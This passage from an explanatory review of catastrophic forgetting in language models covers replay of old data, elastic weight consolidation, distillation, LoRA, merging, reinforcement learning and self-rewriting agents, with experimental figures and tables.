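The paper attributes this to limited capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, and a small model trained on a huge amount of text uses up that capacity. One model with 6 million weights was trained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or 17,000 tokens per weight. Further training on Spanish improved its Spanish only by making its English worse, even with a penalty against forgetting. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. Some developers now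 train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run, and those models may have the least room for anything new.

Broad pretraining therefore protects a model from forgetting as long as it leaves the model spare capacity. However, the direct evidence for this capacity limit comes from models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

### How much old data developers mix in

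Fine-tuning usually involves millions of tokens, but continued pretraining involves billions or trillions, so it needs more replay. Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of other English text or 200 billion tokens of German. Replayed Pile tokens replaced new ones, so all runs within a column pair used the same amount of compute, except the joint baseline, which trained from scratch on both the Pile and the new data. Before the model saw any new data, its loss on the Pile was 2.17 (lower is better).

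| Replay share | Pile, after English | New English | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying old text as 1% of the training data removed about two-thirds of the forgetting caused by the new English text and about half of that caused by German. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for English and 25% for German, because larger shares improved the average loss little further and left less room for new text. At these shares, the continued models came close to the baseline trained jointly on old and new data, with a fraction of the compute. The English result also held for a model with 10 billion weights.

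They also found that the learning rate matters. Most developers lower it almost to zero by the end of pretraining. Raising it again lets the model learn the new data properly but increases forgetting, so a higher rate is combined with replay. They recommend first trying several replay shares on a small budget, since the differences appear very early in training.

Recipes used in practice include similar or larger shares of old data. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 30% old data when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on six trillion further tokens. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its language ability. *DACP* (2025), a project on summarising phone conversations, mixed 25 billion tokens of conversation data with 25 billion tokens of general educational web text. These recipes worked, but they give little evidence of how small the share could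 have been.

Replaying a fixed share of old text throughout training also protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. In Thede and colleagues' German experiment, fixed replay reduced forgetting in every category of knowledge, but the categories most vulnerable without it remained the most vulnerable. Their method, which picks old passages whose loss has risen, replayed more text from those categories and narrowed the differences. On legal text, it learned the new material as well as a fixed 10% share did, and general test scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

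### When old data helps the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the new task, though it is usually assumed to reduce it. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then fine-tuned them on only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out examples of the new material. For instructions, the improvement was as large as they would have expected from 1.87 times as much new data. For code, which the web text mostly lacked, it was equivalent to only 1.09 times as much.

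Bethune and colleagues saw the same effect when new data were scarce. A model that trains repeatedly on a small set starts to memorise it, and varied old text counteracts this. If so, the benefit should shrink as the new data grow, which would explain why the much longer German runs showed a small disadvantage and no benefit.

Replay helped most when pretraining had contained little of the new material. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the new data into pretraining, replay stopped helping. Consistent with this, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models pretrained on data from a domain kept their advantage over models that were not, however much replay the others received. Only those who do the pretraining can include the new data at that stage, though.

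### Stand-ins for a closed corpus

Meta never published the pretraining text for its Llama models, so Kotha and Liang substituted public collections. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 200 million tokens of Basque, mixed with general web text from SlimPajama, and its accuracy on Basque questions was 2% higher than with plain fine-tuning. Replaying public instruction data while a model learned to navigate websites raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Both gains were on the new task, so they don't show how well substitute data protects old abilities.

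*Forgetting in Language Models* tested replay with stand-in text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights, on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on the stand-in text caused more forgetting than no replay. When the stand-in text was used only to check that the model's predictions had not changed, there was almost no forgetting.

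This is probably because ordinary training on another model's data gives the network a second new thing to learn. But when Thede and colleagues trained a Qwen model on German, ordinary training on stand-in data still roughly halved the drop in test accuracy. The two experiments used different models, stand-in texts and new tasks, so it's unclear which of these differences matters.

### Penalties on important weights

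Other methods try to do without old examples altogether. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets a network change freely except in the weights that mattered most for the old task. Its loss is

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on the new task, $w_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of old training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's importance. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the network gives to answers on the old data, and near a minimum it approximates the curvature of the old loss in that weight. The penalty is thus a cheap version of the earlier formula for damage, $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$. It keeps the curvature for each weight and drops every entry of $H$ that links two different weights.

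The two-weight network shows why the missing entries matter. After task A its weights are (1, 1), and the curvature for each weight is 2. Training on task B with $\lambda = 1$ now minimises $w_1^2 + (w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights become (0.5, 1), so the network outputs 1.5 for task A instead of 2, and 0.5 for task B instead of 0. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the error on A but increases the error on B, and a smaller one does the opposite. No value leads to (0, 2), which solves both tasks, because the penalty holds the second weight at 1 when it needs to rise to make up for the fall in the first. With all of $H$ the penalty would become $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and training would reach (0, 2), as it does when it replays A's one example. But for a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to store.

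EWC needs the old data once, to compute the importances, so someone who downloads a model without its training data must estimate them from substitute data. It also stores two extra numbers for every weight, which for a large language model can take more space than a useful replay buffer. In the robot study described earlier, a similar penalty gave unreliable results. Those results come from one kind of model, but they fit what we would expect from the small example.

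### Distillation from the old model

Knowledge distillation, which some of the image methods described earlier use, protects the model's outputs instead of its weights. For a language model, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' probabilities for the next word:

$$\sum_{v} p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every word $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

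The method still needs text to run the models on, but the old model can generate it. An instruction-tuned model normally responds to a request, but when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received only the marker that opens a document, it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical abstract or a few lines of code. In the Verilog experiment, distillation on this text worked as well as distillation on stand-in data.

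Ordinary training on text the old model wrote pushes the weights in the same direction as distillation on average, but with more noise. If the old model gave "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, a sample contains only one of the two words, while distillation uses both probabilities at every step.

A second experiment compared this approach with real replay. A model with 205 million weights was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The model forgot least when trained with distillation, and it made little difference whether the text came from the real corpus or from the model. Ordinary replay did slightly worse. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much more. A developer without the old data may therefore lose little by generating a substitute, at least when the model can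 imitate its own training data well and has enough capacity to learn the new material.

Replay of either kind also shortened training. Plain fine-tuning forgets less at a low learning rate but needs many more steps to reach the same result. With old or generated text in the mixture, the model could train at a high learning rate without the extra forgetting.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models with fewer resources. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% as many. Removing the correction restores the old model exactly, so a company can keep one correction per task and switch between them, provided it knows which task each request belongs to.

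With the correction switched on, the model can still forget. In the mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LoRA, because the experiment used one low learning rate throughout and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. But there is no strong reason to expect a small correction to be harmless. Palit and colleagues restored many old facts by removing just the strongest mode from each matrix's change, so a rank-one change to each matrix was enough to hide those facts.

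Model merging, which averages the weights of the old and the fine-tuned model, also takes little compute and needs no old data. Thede and colleagues found that merged models learned the new domain better than models trained with replay, but only by forgetting substantially more. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting in released models.

### Training on the model's own answers

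In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it on text that somebody else wrote. Because the model's own answers already have a fairly high probability, reinforcement learning should produce smaller errors and need smaller weight changes. Self-distillation applies the same idea without a reward. The model answers a question with help, such as a worked example in its prompt, and then trains to give similar answers without the help.

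Results from released models give the argument little support, though it is plausible. Harmon and colleagues looked at models that had learned to reason step by step, some through reinforcement learning and some by imitating written solutions. Forgetting was so similar in the two groups that they did not report them separately. One of the models that forgot most, a mathematics model from the Qwen family, was trained with reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced models' general ability, a loss that its researchers called an "alignment tax".

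The released models differed in size, data and length of training, and those differences could hide a real advantage for reinforcement learning. A fair test would teach the same model the same new skill by each method, with and without replay, and compare old abilities once each version had learned the skill equally well. Until such a test is done, training on the model's own answers is a less safe choice than replay or distillation, which both include a direct check on old behaviour.

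### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Changing the weights is too slow for a system that should learn from each day's work, so some developers freeze the model and let it revise the text and code around it, such as its standing instructions (the system prompt), notes and tools. Catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense is impossible here because the weights don't change. However, Chen, Huang and colleagues found in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (October 2026) that such agents still forget.

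The study tested three methods on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA rewrites one section of the system prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the notes and the program that runs the agent. ReasoningBank leaves the prompt unchanged, saves a note after each task and retrieves the most similar note for the next one. Each agent worked through groups of 50 tasks, such as querying a particular database or handling customer requests, without being told when one group ended and another began.

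All three methods improved the agents on average. GEPA gained the most, 6.2 percentage points on a group by the end of that group's tasks, but it also lost the most, 4.3 points, to interference from the other groups. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9.

Forgetting was worst when two consecutive groups of tasks looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In the first group, customers left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, customers supplied everything and a needless question counted against the agent. GEPA raised accuracy on the first group by 15.5 points, then lost 13 of them when it rewrote its instructions for the second. By the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a note from the second group for 52% of the tasks in the first, because the requests were worded almost identically.

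Chen and colleagues then interleaved four groups of tasks at random, the equivalent of the standard remedy for networks. The table shows the average gain over the original instructions at the end of 200 tasks, in percentage points:

| Method | Groups in sequence | Groups interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| GEPA | +5.8 | +0.9 |
| Meta-Harness | +0.8 | +1.9 |

Interleaving removed most of GEPA's gain and helped Meta-Harness by about a point, which could be noise. With GEPA, the rules for different groups competed for space in one prompt. One database's share of the prompt fell from 37% after 50 tasks to 6% after 200, although tasks on that database kept arriving. The agent ended up worse on both databases than with its original instructions.

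McClelland and colleagues held that learning must be gradual as well as interleaved, which probably explains why prompt rewriting differs from network training. Rewriting a prompt is a large step that can delete a whole rule because of a few recent tasks. But Chen and colleagues did not test smaller edits.
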